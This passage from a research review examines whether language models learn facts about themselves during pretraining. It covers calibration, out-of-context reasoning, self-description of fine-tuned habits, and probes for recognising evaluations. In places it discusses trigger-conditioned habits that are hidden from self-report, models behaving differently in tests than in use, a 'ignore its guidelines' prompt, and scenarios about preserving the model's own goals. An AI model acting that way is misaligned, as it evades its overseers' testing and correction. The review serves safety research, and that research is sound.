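Networks do have information about whether they can recall a given fact, which varies from case to case and is not in the text. For example, two networks may be given the same text about a minor footballer's birthplace when only one has memorised the answer.

Prediction loss rewards a network for taking this into account. Suppose its favourite answer is right a fraction a of the time, and it gives that answer probability c. Compared with giving it probability a, its expected loss is higher by the divergence

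a ln(a/c) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − c))

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a network that is 70% confident on questions where it is 60% accurate. Its average loss is 0.023 nats per question higher than it would be at 60% confidence. At 99% confidence, the extra loss would be 1.17 nats per question.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general argument for expecting networks to be calibrated, meaning that answers they give a probability of 60% are right about 60% of the time. One can multiply the probability of every answer above some threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If changing s slightly from 1 would reduce the loss, the network has not reached a minimum, and gradient descent can still easily improve it. A network that can implement this rescaling should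 therefore end up calibrated.

A network that is calibrated on average can reduce its loss further by distinguishing the facts it recalls reliably from those it does not. Suppose it recalls half of a set of facts with 90% accuracy and the other half with 10% accuracy. If it always gives its top answer a probability of 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, and its loss from predicting whether that answer is right is 0.69 nats per fact. If it can tell the two halves apart and assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.33 nats. If one token in a hundred depends on such a fact, the average loss per token falls by about 0.0037 nats. This is about the same reduction as the temperature adjustment would give if models had written 7% of the corpus, and it requires no model-written text.

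Nakkiran and his coauthors tested whether this extends to whole answers, which can be phrased in many ways. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

Their explanation comes close to requiring self-knowledge. To reduce the total probability of every answer that means "Paris", a network must adjust its first token, before it has chosen between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". It therefore needs some estimate of what it will answer, though it doesn't need the right answer. The researchers proved that calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this type left to make. They assume that pretraining finds all the easy improvements,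 and their experiments support the consequences of that assumption. Calibration became unreliable when models reasoned at length before answering, as one would expect if they could not predict where the reasoning would lead.

Post-training with reinforcement learning also damaged the ability. This reverses the pattern in the introspection experiments, where only post-trained models could report on their internal states. Here, the base model has the ability because having it lowers the pretraining loss.

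In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) looked for the corresponding signal inside the network. They gave models unfinished statements about films, songs, cities and footballers, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They counted a fact as known if most tokens of the right answer were among the model's 500 most likely candidates, and as forgotten if most were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A linear probe on Gemma 2 2B's activity just before the answer distinguished the two with 82% accuracy, compared with 51% for guessing. The cases were easy to separate because the labels left out everything in between. The definition of "known" was also loose, since an answer could rank only four-hundredth and still qualify.

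The probe found no useful signal in Pythia-70M. In larger Pythia models, its advantage over guessing grew from 2.8 percentage points at 1.4 billion weights to 12.0 points at 12 billion. Much of that growth comes from the baseline, because smaller models had forgotten most of the facts and always answering "forgotten" already scored well. The chance that the probe ranks a random known fact above a random forgotten one does not depend on this balance. It was 55% for the smallest model and between 84% and 86% for the other three. The signal seems to appear somewhere below 1.4 billion weights and change little in larger models.

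The signal also appears early in training. In saved copies of Pythia-1.4B, the probe found no signal at the start. Its accuracy then rose quickly on the examples it was trained on and more gradually on new ones. Tamoyan and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the signal to lower its loss, and they say it is unknown how next-token training produces it. The argument from calibration offers a possible reason why training would favour such a signal, but establishing that link would require an experiment that removed the signal and measured the loss on facts the network cannot recall.

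### Whether these signals are self-locating

Unlike a web address, the signal of coming failure is about the network itself. But a pocket calculator that displays "error" also signals something about its own operation, without any representation of being a calculator. Similarly, a weak response from whatever mechanism recalls facts could flatten the network's probabilities directly. In pretraining, the "answer" that Nakkiran's network has to anticipate is only its prediction of what somebody else wrote.

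Training a network to report its history also does not show that it understands what it is reporting. The model that named an alias's training stage had learned to output "A" or "B" depending on an internal difference. It could have learned this without understanding that the letters stood for periods in its own past, just as it could have learned to output "red" or "blue".

Self-locating knowledge would require a network to apply a description to itself. A network would have such knowledge if, for example, it was trained on text saying that language models of its size rarely recall the birthplaces of minor footballers, and became less confident about birthplaces as a result. This would help very little if the network had a signal like the one in Gemma, because that signal distinguishes one footballer from another and the description only gives an average over all of them.

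## Whether facts read in training are put to use without a prompt

If a statement about language models changed a network's predictions on a page about football, the network would be using a fact that is not on the page. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is not in the context. The reasoning may happen while the network computes its prediction, or it may have happened earlier, during training.

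A network can benefit from having read about its own corpus only if it can use those facts without a prompt, because a document such as a weather report does not come with a paper describing the corpus. The network has to store facts about models and corpora, recall them without a prompt, combine facts from separate documents, and apply the result to itself. Researchers have tested the first three abilities much more than the last, nearly always by fine-tuning an already trained model on a small set of invented facts.

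### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund and colleagues used invented chatbots in their test. According to one training document, the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and according to another, a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The researchers then ask, in English, how Latent's AI would respond to "What's the weather like today?". The correct response is a German sentence about the weather. The prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German, and the network isn't allowed to write out its reasoning first, so it has to connect Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German internally. This is the two-hop version of the test; in the one-hop version, the prompt names Pangolin.

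They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven such chatbots. Among the others, one gave a country's calling code, one gave the opposite of an adjective, and Quokka replied to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". No training document showed any of the seven answering a prompt.

The simplest method, training on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot, failed. GPT-3-175B passed at most 6% of the one-hop tests, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading. They then had ChatGPT rephrase each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. It reached 37% when they also added 50 worked examples for each of three other chatbots that were not in the test, but the worked examples did not help without the paraphrases.

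The scores behind these averages varied widely by task. In the 37% run, GPT-3-175B scored about 100% as Quokka, 70% on opposites and 60% on calling codes, but zero on answering in German, the task used to illustrate the experiment. Quokka's description included its stock sentence, so the model could pass that test by repeating what it had read. Without Quokka, the average is 25%.

Even the smallest models learned to recall the chatbots' descriptions about as well as they could, as measured by newly worded questions about what each chatbot did. Acting on the descriptions depended much more on model size. Accuracy at this was 10%, 14%, 29% and 37% across the four GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest. Some of that rise has nothing to do with recall, since larger models also follow instructions better when the instructions are in the prompt.

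However, the prompt in the one-hop test names Pangolin before the question and again as the speaker of the answer. The network can therefore answer by predicting what a named character would write, as it would for Sherlock Holmes, without taking itself to be that character. In pretraining, a recipe or a match report has no such label in front of it.

The fine-tuning set was also tiny, about 3,000 short documents, all about chatbots. Berglund and colleagues tried to make it more like pretraining data by mixing in ordinary web text, and accuracy fell only modestly even when web text made up 80% of the mix. This gives some support to the idea that networks could use such facts after pretraining, but documents about how a corpus was made would make up far less than 20% of that corpus.

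### Which statements a network takes in

A real corpus contains many statements about language models that are out of date, mistaken or invented. To benefit from the accurate ones, a model has to give them more weight. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues labeled each description of a chatbot with a source, either "TechNews" or "BusinessNews", and made the two sources disagree. For 40 of the 60 chatbots, they added further descriptions without a source, which agreed with TechNews in a set proportion of cases. They then asked GPT-3-175B about the other 20. The model gave the TechNews version in 92% of its answers when TechNews had been right 75% of the time, and almost always when it had been right 90% or 100% of the time. These questions only required the model to recall a description. Early results were inconclusive when the model also had to act on the more reliable description.

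Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied a similar effect in a setup more closely tied to prediction loss. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained Pythia-2.8B on two types of document. The first linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz is Cleopatra", and began with one of two random strings that served as sources. The second asked and answered questions about the alias. Links marked with one string always agreed with the answers, and links marked with the other never did. Learning the reliable links therefore helped the model predict other training text.

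In a second stage, the network trained only on new links, with no questions, so treating the two strings differently brought no benefit. Its answers to later questions showed that it still learned more from the links with the reliable string. The effect was small but clear, and it grew with model size, becoming noticeable at about a billion weights. A weak version also appeared in a small language model trained from scratch on an artificial number task, so the effect does not depend on ordinary pretraining.

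One possible explanation concerns how training on one document affects the loss on another. Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on a linking statement, and g_Q the gradient on a related question and answer. A small training step of size η on the statement changes the loss on the answer by about

−η g_D · g_Q

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning the statement also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients were better aligned for statements with the reliable string, even before the network had trained on those statements. They are not sure what causes the alignment, and they cannot explain why, on one test, the network learned even more from statements marked with a string it had never seen.

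This result bears on how networks store facts. If a paper about a corpus helped a network predict the rest of the corpus, training could make the network absorb similar papers more readily. But the paper would have to help with prediction first. In the experiment, every reliable link helped the network answer several questions about the same person, whereas a paper about deduplication would help it predict very few tokens.

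Word order limits what a network can do with such a paper. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw the effect only when the person's name came after the alias. Berglund and colleagues mention a more general finding that a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not become more likely to give Smith's name when asked who the mayor was. Likewise, a network trained on a paper stating that corpus D replaces telephone numbers with a placeholder learns to recall the placeholder when given D. To work out that an ordinary page containing the placeholder comes from D, the network must recall D when given the placeholder.

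A more capable model can sometimes use facts from its training that the prompt does not state. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on the names and habits of invented chatbots, but on no dialogues with them. When shown examples of typical responses, it could correctly name at least one of the chatbots. This is close to what a self-locating reader has to do, which is to recognise that a stored description fits the text at hand. But GPT-4o could identify a chatbot from responses in its prompt without taking that chatbot to be itself.

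### Facts that no document states

Developers do not document everything about a corpus, and a network might have to infer the rest. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models can infer a fact from evidence scattered over thousands of documents in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". No document identified these places, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked afterwards which city a place was, the models gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time. In a multiple-choice test where the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, the models also gave the right local food a 57% probability.

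Inferring the hidden cause could lower the loss here, because a network that has identified City 50337 as Paris can use what it has learned about geography to predict the remaining distances. The experiment does not show whether the models did this. Their average error was 283 kilometres for faraway cities, but they did worse for nearby ones, whose short distances were missing from the training data, so they were apparently not just calculating distances from Paris's location.

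The invented name may have helped by giving the network a place to store what it inferred. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B. They froze the network and trained a single vector, which they added to its internal activity wherever the name appeared. This was enough for the model to answer questions about the hidden city. When they instead fine-tuned all the layers, the model failed almost completely, probably because it had overfitted. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues used a similar method in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained only the vectors for new tokens, on statements such as a < b and b < c, and then tested the network on relations it had not seen, such as a < c.

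Not every page in a base model's corpus has a name in front of it. Treutlein and colleagues ran the closest test of that situation, training models to predict an output number from an input number. Each document gave three such pairs with random inputs, all following the same rule, such as "subtract 1" or "multiply by 3". Each model's training data used two rules, but nothing in the text named them or indicated that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two rules from a list of five, they did better than chance but poorly.

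The models' predictions had little room left to improve, but the models were poor at stating how the data was produced. At least in this case, a network can fit the regularities of its training text without a usable account of where they come from. GPT-4 stated the rules better than GPT-3.5 but predicted the outputs no better, so the extra knowledge does not seem to have come with a lower loss.

### Joining two facts

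To use the documentation of its corpus, a network may need to combine two facts, such as "this page is from D" and "pages in D end before March 2023". Berglund and colleagues tested this ability with a two-hop test, in which LLaMA-13B had the best average score, 9%. A model could reach that score by passing 63% of the tests for one of the seven chatbots and none for the others. The GPT-3 models succeeded almost only at answering in German, and only with one wording of the prompt. With another wording, the largest GPT-3 model scored zero on that task even in the easier one-hop test.

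In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included a question that required both, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers then asked the models the same kind of question about 243 other pairs.

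The models recalled the individual facts very well and usually found the city if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For Llama and a Qwen model, the loss on the correct city was also about the same as the loss on answers shuffled between questions, so being able to recall both facts did not noticeably improve their predictions.

The order of the layers does not seem to explain the failure. A network must look up Russ's wife in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace, but if training placed facts in layers at random, about half of the chains would be in a workable order and accuracy would be near 50%. Training the first fact into early layers and the second into later ones did not help, and neither did an extra training objective that pushed Llama to represent "Hay" partway through. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network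 represents Hay in two forms that may not connect, because the first fact trains it to produce "Hay" as an output and the second trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input.

The same models could join the facts, at least some of the time, if both were in the same training document, if both were in the prompt, or if one came from pretraining. For example, Llama learned in fine-tuning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and it already knew who created Scala. It correctly answered about 20% of questions that combined two such facts without writing out any reasoning first. It knew the pretraining fact only about 65% of the time, so it joined the two in about 30% of the cases where it knew both. The loss on the correct answers was also well below the loss on random ones.

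So combining stored facts can improve a network's predictions, but in that case the network was predicting the answer to a question that clearly called for both facts. None of the experiments on out-of-context reasoning described here measures a reduction in loss on a pretraining corpus, where most pages contain no such cue.

The exceptions suggest that it would be easy for a network reading about its corpus, D, to link the corpus's name to its rules, because a paper on D gives both in the same document. Linking an ordinary page to D would be harder, because the page does not mention D and the paper does not mention the page.

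Recent models combine facts better than older ones, at least when all the facts come from pretraining. Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), which Evans calls a notable update on past work. The models had to answer questions at once, without writing out their reasoning. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death.

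| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so the trend is not perfectly regular. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but could not rule out a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

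A network can also score well on real facts by using a shortcut. If many pages mention both Scarlett Johansson and the United States, it may guess that the United States hosted the Olympics in the year she was born without recalling the year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Greenblatt reduced the problem by chaining unrelated facts, such as a scientist's age and a list of Oscar winners.

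The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the numbers, the two-fact scores were 17% and 46%. The numbers carry no information about the answer, but the network runs through all its layers at each one, so it does more computation before it has to respond. A long document might allow similar extra computation, because the network also processes every token between an early clue and the word the clue helps to predict. If so, networks may combine facts more often in pretraining than tests with a short question suggest.

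The main obstacle appears to be recalling facts from the weights, rather than combining them. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-fact and three-fact question correctly.

These models had finished training, so the results do not show when the ability develops. Ye and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on artificial facts. The networks first memorised the facts, then combined them in ways like those in the training data, and only later combined them more generally. If language models develop the same way, they would gain little from combining facts about a corpus until fairly late in training, when they had already learned much about that corpus from the text itself.

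### A reward that only readers found

Reading about a hidden opportunity can make a large difference in reinforcement learning. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned two sets of copies of LLaMA-7B on chatbot descriptions, leaving the descriptions of Pangolin out of one set's data. They then trained all the copies to write one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin, with a reward of

R = sentiment + 10 × German

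where the sentiment score runs from 0 to 1 and "German" is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompts were in English and did not mention German.

The copies that were not trained on text about Pangolin learned to write glowing reviews in English and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95. The copies that were trained on it were writing 88% of their reviews in German after 500 steps and reached an average reward of 9.16. The training data for the two groups differed by less than 10%.

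The descriptions helped so much because reinforcement learning scores only what a model writes. Suppose a model replies to an English prompt in German once in ten million attempts. Training would probably never sample a German reply and give it the larger reward. If reading about Pangolin raised that rate to one in a thousand, a few thousand attempts would be enough to produce a German reply, and training could then make German more and more common. Similarly, Imran and colleagues found that GPT-4o took on more of a chatbot's characteristic behaviour during repeated training if it had first read a description of that behaviour.

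In pretraining, the network does not have to discover the right output itself, because the corpus supplies the correct next token however unlikely the network considered it. If the network gave German a probability of one in ten million, the first German text would still push it strongly towards German. Reading about the regularity beforehand could prevent a few bad predictions, but would seldom determine whether the network learned it. The tenfold reward is therefore better evidence of the value of situational awareness in post-training than of its effect on prediction loss.

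This experiment, too, tested a named character, since every prompt asked how Pangolin would respond. The models mostly learned a narrow habit rather than a general rule to act as described. Another chatbot, Narwhal, was described as speaking Spanish, but the share of its replies in Spanish rose only from 0.01% to 0.15% while Pangolin came to reply mostly in German.

### Models that describe their own habits

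In 2025, Betley and colleagues asked models about themselves rather than about a named character. They fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way without describing the behaviour, then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?". Models trained on examples of insecure code could reply that their code was insecure. Other models learned to prefer risky gambles, or to steer a conversation so that the other person said a secret word.

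Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on whether models apply facts to themselves, because the models connected the word "you" with habits that no document had attributed to them. But they had been through post-training, which gives a model a default speaker that a base model lacks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* shows that the speaker can matter a lot even after post-training. Models gave no false reports of injected concepts in the ordinary chat format, but did give them when the prompt asked for a story about an AI reporting on its internal state.

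Later work suggests a simple explanation for the self-descriptions. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments with open models, but let fine-tuning change very little. In a single layer with weights W and input x, they replaced the output Wx with

Wx + αB(Ax)

where α is a constant, B is a vector and Ax is a single number. Fine-tuning could choose A and B, but the change could only ever push the network's activity along the one direction B, by a larger or smaller amount. The models still described their new habits correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 85% of those about code, and 66% and 56% of those about two secret words. Adding one fixed vector, whatever the input, worked about as well.

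Wang and colleagues had found the same for risk in Gemma. Fine-tuning on risky or safe choices shifted the network's activity in nearly the same direction whether the text was a gamble or an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to play safe, this shift favoured words such as "cautious" and "lowering". The researchers hypothesise that the network already represents a concept like caution and uses it for many purposes, and that fine-tuning strengthens it on all text. The model would then pick the safer gamble, and would also correctly pick the word "safe" when asked about itself, without having to observe its own choices.

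The same mechanism could explain why narrow training sometimes changes a model's behaviour so broadly. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a case in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act more generally as though it came from that century. Such generalisation is not reliably accurate. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models draw both correct and false conclusions from new facts through the same process of associating concepts, and that the outcome depends on whether the concepts are causally related. A network that came to associate itself with "language model" in this way might also treat another model's cut-off date or maker as its own.

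Bozoukov and colleagues also found no general ability in the model to describe itself. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost perpendicular, and using one in place of the other produced correct self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. The model seems to have a separate description for each habit, with no common component that represents the model as having the habit.

A network could in principle store "This text is in corpus D" in the same way, as a fixed shift in its activity. But ordinary training would find any such shift that improved predictions, even if the shift had no connection to the name D or to the network itself.

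A model needs more than a fixed description to recognise its stage of development, because it has to tell one situation from another. Wang and colleagues tested a similar ability by training Gemma to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to play safe otherwise. Gemma learned to do this almost perfectly, even when the researchers trained only a single vector, which they added whether or not the trigger was present. After the training, Gemma was worse than before at reporting that its behaviour depended on a trigger, although Betley and colleagues had more success with other models. A model that behaved well in tests and badly in use would have the same kind of conditional habit, and Gemma's results suggest that a model can acquire such a habit without being able to report it.

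## What models know about themselves before post-training

The models that described their own habits had all been through post-training. To see what pretraining contributes, researchers can test base models or compare one model's checkpoints (copies saved during training) from the first step to the finished assistant. Few developers publish checkpoints from every stage, so much of the evidence comes from small open models.

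### One sentence through training

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tracked how models complete the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" across 34 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and 32 of the base version of OLMo 2 1B. At each checkpoint, Šekrst compared the probabilities of six possible next words: "feelings", "emotions", "opinions", "access", "hands" and "data". These probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so they show only how likely each word is relative to the other five.

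Before training, Pythia-410M gave "feelings" 0.09 and "access" 0.39. By step 2,000 of 143,000, "feelings" had fallen to 0.0007 and "access" had risen to 0.98. At the end of training, they were 0.005 and 0.94. OLMo 2 changed in the same direction, with its figure for "feelings" falling from 0.15 to 0.0013 over four trillion tokens.

The two models were trained on text from different eras. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, dates from before chatbot transcripts were common, and the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in its 383 billion tokens. Dolma, which Šekrst used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's corpus, includes such transcripts and contains the phrase 0.28 times per billion tokens. Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to learn the chatbots' formula from this material, but the probability it assigned to "feelings" stayed low throughout pretraining.

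Supervised fine-tuning then raised the figure for "feelings" about 200-fold, to 0.246, which is close to "access" at 0.242 and slightly below "opinions" at 0.297. The factor is approximate because the figure for "feelings" ranged from 0.0006 to 0.0021 across the last few base checkpoints. Later stages of post-training changed the figure little.

The fine-tuning data contain the phrase 2,664 times per billion tokens, about 9,500 times Dolma's rate. The total counts are much closer, because pretraining used four trillion tokens and one pass through the fine-tuning data is only 0.65 billion. At Dolma's rate, OLMo 2's pretraining data would contain the phrase about 1,100 times, compared with about 1,700 times in the fine-tuning data. If expecting the phrase reduces the loss by 3 nats each time it appears, it lowers the average loss per token by less than a billionth of a nat in pretraining and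 by about 0.000008 nats in fine-tuning.

### What the probability of a sentence shows

Šekrst attributes the early preference for "access" to ordinary English. "I don't have access" appears about 31 times as often as "I don't have feelings" in the Pile, and 34 times as often in Dolma. A network could therefore favour "access" even if the words "As an AI language model" had no effect on its prediction. Phrase frequency cannot be the whole explanation, since the final Pythia checkpoint favoured "access" by 195 to 1 and OLMo 2 by about 740 to 1. The opening words probably strengthened the preference, perhaps because they suggest technical writing.

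"Access" is also a good answer, because a language model on its own has no access to the web or to anyone's files. The fall in "feelings" therefore does not mean that the network was becoming worse informed about language models. Fine-tuning then taught it what assistants say, which a network can learn in the same way as it learns what weather forecasters say, so the later rise does not show that it had discovered something about itself.

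Šekrst also compares sentences about a mental life with mechanical ones, such as "I feel anxious today" and "I run on GPUs today". Over ten such pairs, the OLMo 2 base model gave the mental sentences a log probability that was higher by an average of 1.11 per token. The gap was smaller in the released assistant, at 0.87.

The sentence about GPUs (the chips that run most language models) describes the network correctly, but the network is right to assign it a lower probability because nearly every "I" in the corpus refers to a person. Even a model with accurate information about itself would have to predict what those people write, so a low probability for a true self-description doesn't show that the model lacks that information.

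### Characters who are machines

Šekrst also had the models continue text in their own words. The prompts covered ten claims, such as that the speaker is conscious or afraid of being shut down, in five settings, including a plain question and a story about a chatbot. Pythia-410M produced a first-person statement of being an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and inspection showed that all 62 were accidental. It usually answered as a person would, for example as someone talking to a reporter.

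The OLMo 2 base model produced 765 such statements in 40,000 continuations, and 74% of them were in the story about a chatbot. The rate was 0.8% when the prompt was a plain question, such as "Are you conscious?" Across all prompts, 29% of continuations referred to an AI in the third person. The model had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves, as human novelists can.

The first-person statements were absent after one billion tokens and present by 147 billion, but they became no more common by four trillion. This suggests that self-description does not grow steadily as prediction improves, at least in a model of this size.

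Networks learn about characters early in pretraining, so slow learning is not the explanation. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activity of OLMo 3 7B that correspond to traits such as being evil or sycophantic. They prompted the model with descriptions of a third person, such as an "Alex" who intends to cause harm, and with descriptions of the opposite, then took the difference in average activity between the two sets. They found usable directions after 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier checkpoints could not write coherently enough to test.

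Adding one of these early directions to the finished assistant's activations also made its answers express the trait more strongly, so post-training had evidently kept the representation. But every prompt was about Alex, so the experiment shows when a network can depict a kind of person, not whether it takes any description to be about itself.

In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of continuations with a first-person AI statement from 1.8% to 31.1%. Much of that increase depended on the chat format, which marks whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst gave the same prompts as plain text, the share was 7.1% for the fine-tuned model and 5.2% for the released assistant. The chat format doesn't explain the 200-fold rise in "feelings", because that sentence was given as plain text at every stage. Fine-tuning seems to have attached the description "AI" mainly to the speaker of the assistant's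 turn. The contrast between formats fits Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that a base model responds to its own text much as it does to anyone else's.

Even in the chat format, the released assistant's descriptions of itself were inconsistent. Its answer was no in 23 of 25 attempts when it was asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when it was told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When it was asked for a diary entry "as yourself", 24 of 25 entries described a human day. The model has about a billion weights, which is very small by current standards, and Šekrst does not claim that the result extends to leading assistants.

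### Recognising a test

Situational awareness also includes recognising one's current stage of development, which researchers have mostly studied by checking whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. An early attempt, the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024), covers seven components of situational awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that one of them is recognising whether a short extract comes from a test or from deployment.

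Base and chat models can score differently on questions about themselves without differing in knowledge, because a base model answers as whichever character the prompt suggests.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau avoided the problem by reading the network's internal activity. They took 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording that indicated a test or ordinary use, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". They averaged the difference in activity between the two versions to get a direction in each layer. They then checked how well this direction separated 100 real user prompts from 100 prompts in MASK, a test of honesty.

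They did this for the 7-billion and 32-billion-weight versions of OLMo 3 at four stages: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and after the training that produced the "Think" reasoning models. The direction already separated the two sets of prompts in the base models. The separation was noticeably better after supervised fine-tuning and improved little in later stages. Directions from the three post-trained stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means two directions are the same). Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger.

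Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge whether the models' responses to MASK gave any sign, even a weak one, that the model thought it was being tested.

| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Such remarks were rare at every stage, and nearly all of those from the post-trained models were weak or ambiguous. The internal measure of how much a prompt looked like a test also did not reliably predict which prompts drew a remark. Its correlation with remarks never exceeded 0.19 at any layer of any model.

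Reinforcement learning can make remarks about being tested more common. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared OLMo 3 32B Think with its successor, OLMo 3.1, which had the same training plus about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OLMo 3.1 mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. This result and the counts of first-person AI statements both indicate that most of what a model says about its situation comes from post-training.

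### A test or the format of a test

The signal in the base models is the more interesting result for pretraining, but it could just be sensitivity to format. Exam questions and lists of benchmark items are common on the web, and a network predicts them better if it recognises them. For instance, it should predict a letter after a question with four lettered options. It can recognise such a page without any idea that someone is testing the reader.

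Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this objection on the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. She trained a linear probe in the usual way, to separate questions in well-known benchmarks from ordinary user messages. She then had another model rewrite ordinary messages as multiple-choice or structured problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as benchmark questions. Rewriting messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure.

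Devbunova trained a probe on examples that mixed formats and purposes. The probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and correctly classified every conversational item she had labelled as a test. This might suggest that the network represents a prompt's purpose separately from its format.

The evidence for that is weaker than the scores make it look. The conversational "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which may contain nothing that marks them as part of a test. The probe could have learned to recognize text from that source. Devbunova treats these items as a rough substitute and concludes that the usual probes cannot isolate awareness of testing, not that models lack it.

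Heidari and colleagues have a partial answer, since their 16 pairs held style and content fixed. However, a direction derived from such pairs can still respond to style when researchers apply it to other prompts. If the word "evaluator" mostly appears near formal questions in the corpus, the network's representation of it may overlap with its representation of formal questions. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their user prompts and benchmark prompts differ in topic, style and length.

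Pushing the models' activity along the direction also led them to make more remarks about being tested, even at the base stage. This shows that the direction influences what the models write, but it came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so pushing along it might simply make the models more likely to mention evaluators.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models separate tests from ordinary use more clearly, as one would expect if they were simply better at recognising formats. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that evaluation awareness covers at least three loosely connected traits. The first is how models answer when they have to say whether something is a test, and these answers mostly tracked its format. The second is how easily those answers can be swayed.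 The third is a signal in the models' internal activity, which persisted across changes of format in models with at least 8 billion weights.

The larger OLMo 3 base model may therefore represent more than the layout of a test. Rewriting ordinary prompts using Devbunova's method and running them through the base checkpoints would test this directly. Even a signal that passed would only show that the network can identify what a text is for, not that it represents itself as the one being tested.

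### Changing what the model reads about AI

Comparing checkpoints cannot show which documents produced a change. *Alignment Pretraining* describes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI.

One model was trained on an ordinary corpus. A second was trained on the same corpus, but with documents that mentioned AI in general or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data, replaced by repeats of other documents. Two more were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

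The researchers then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor that serves its developers or one that preserves the model's own goals. They had based the synthetic documents on one set of scenarios and kept a second set aside. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

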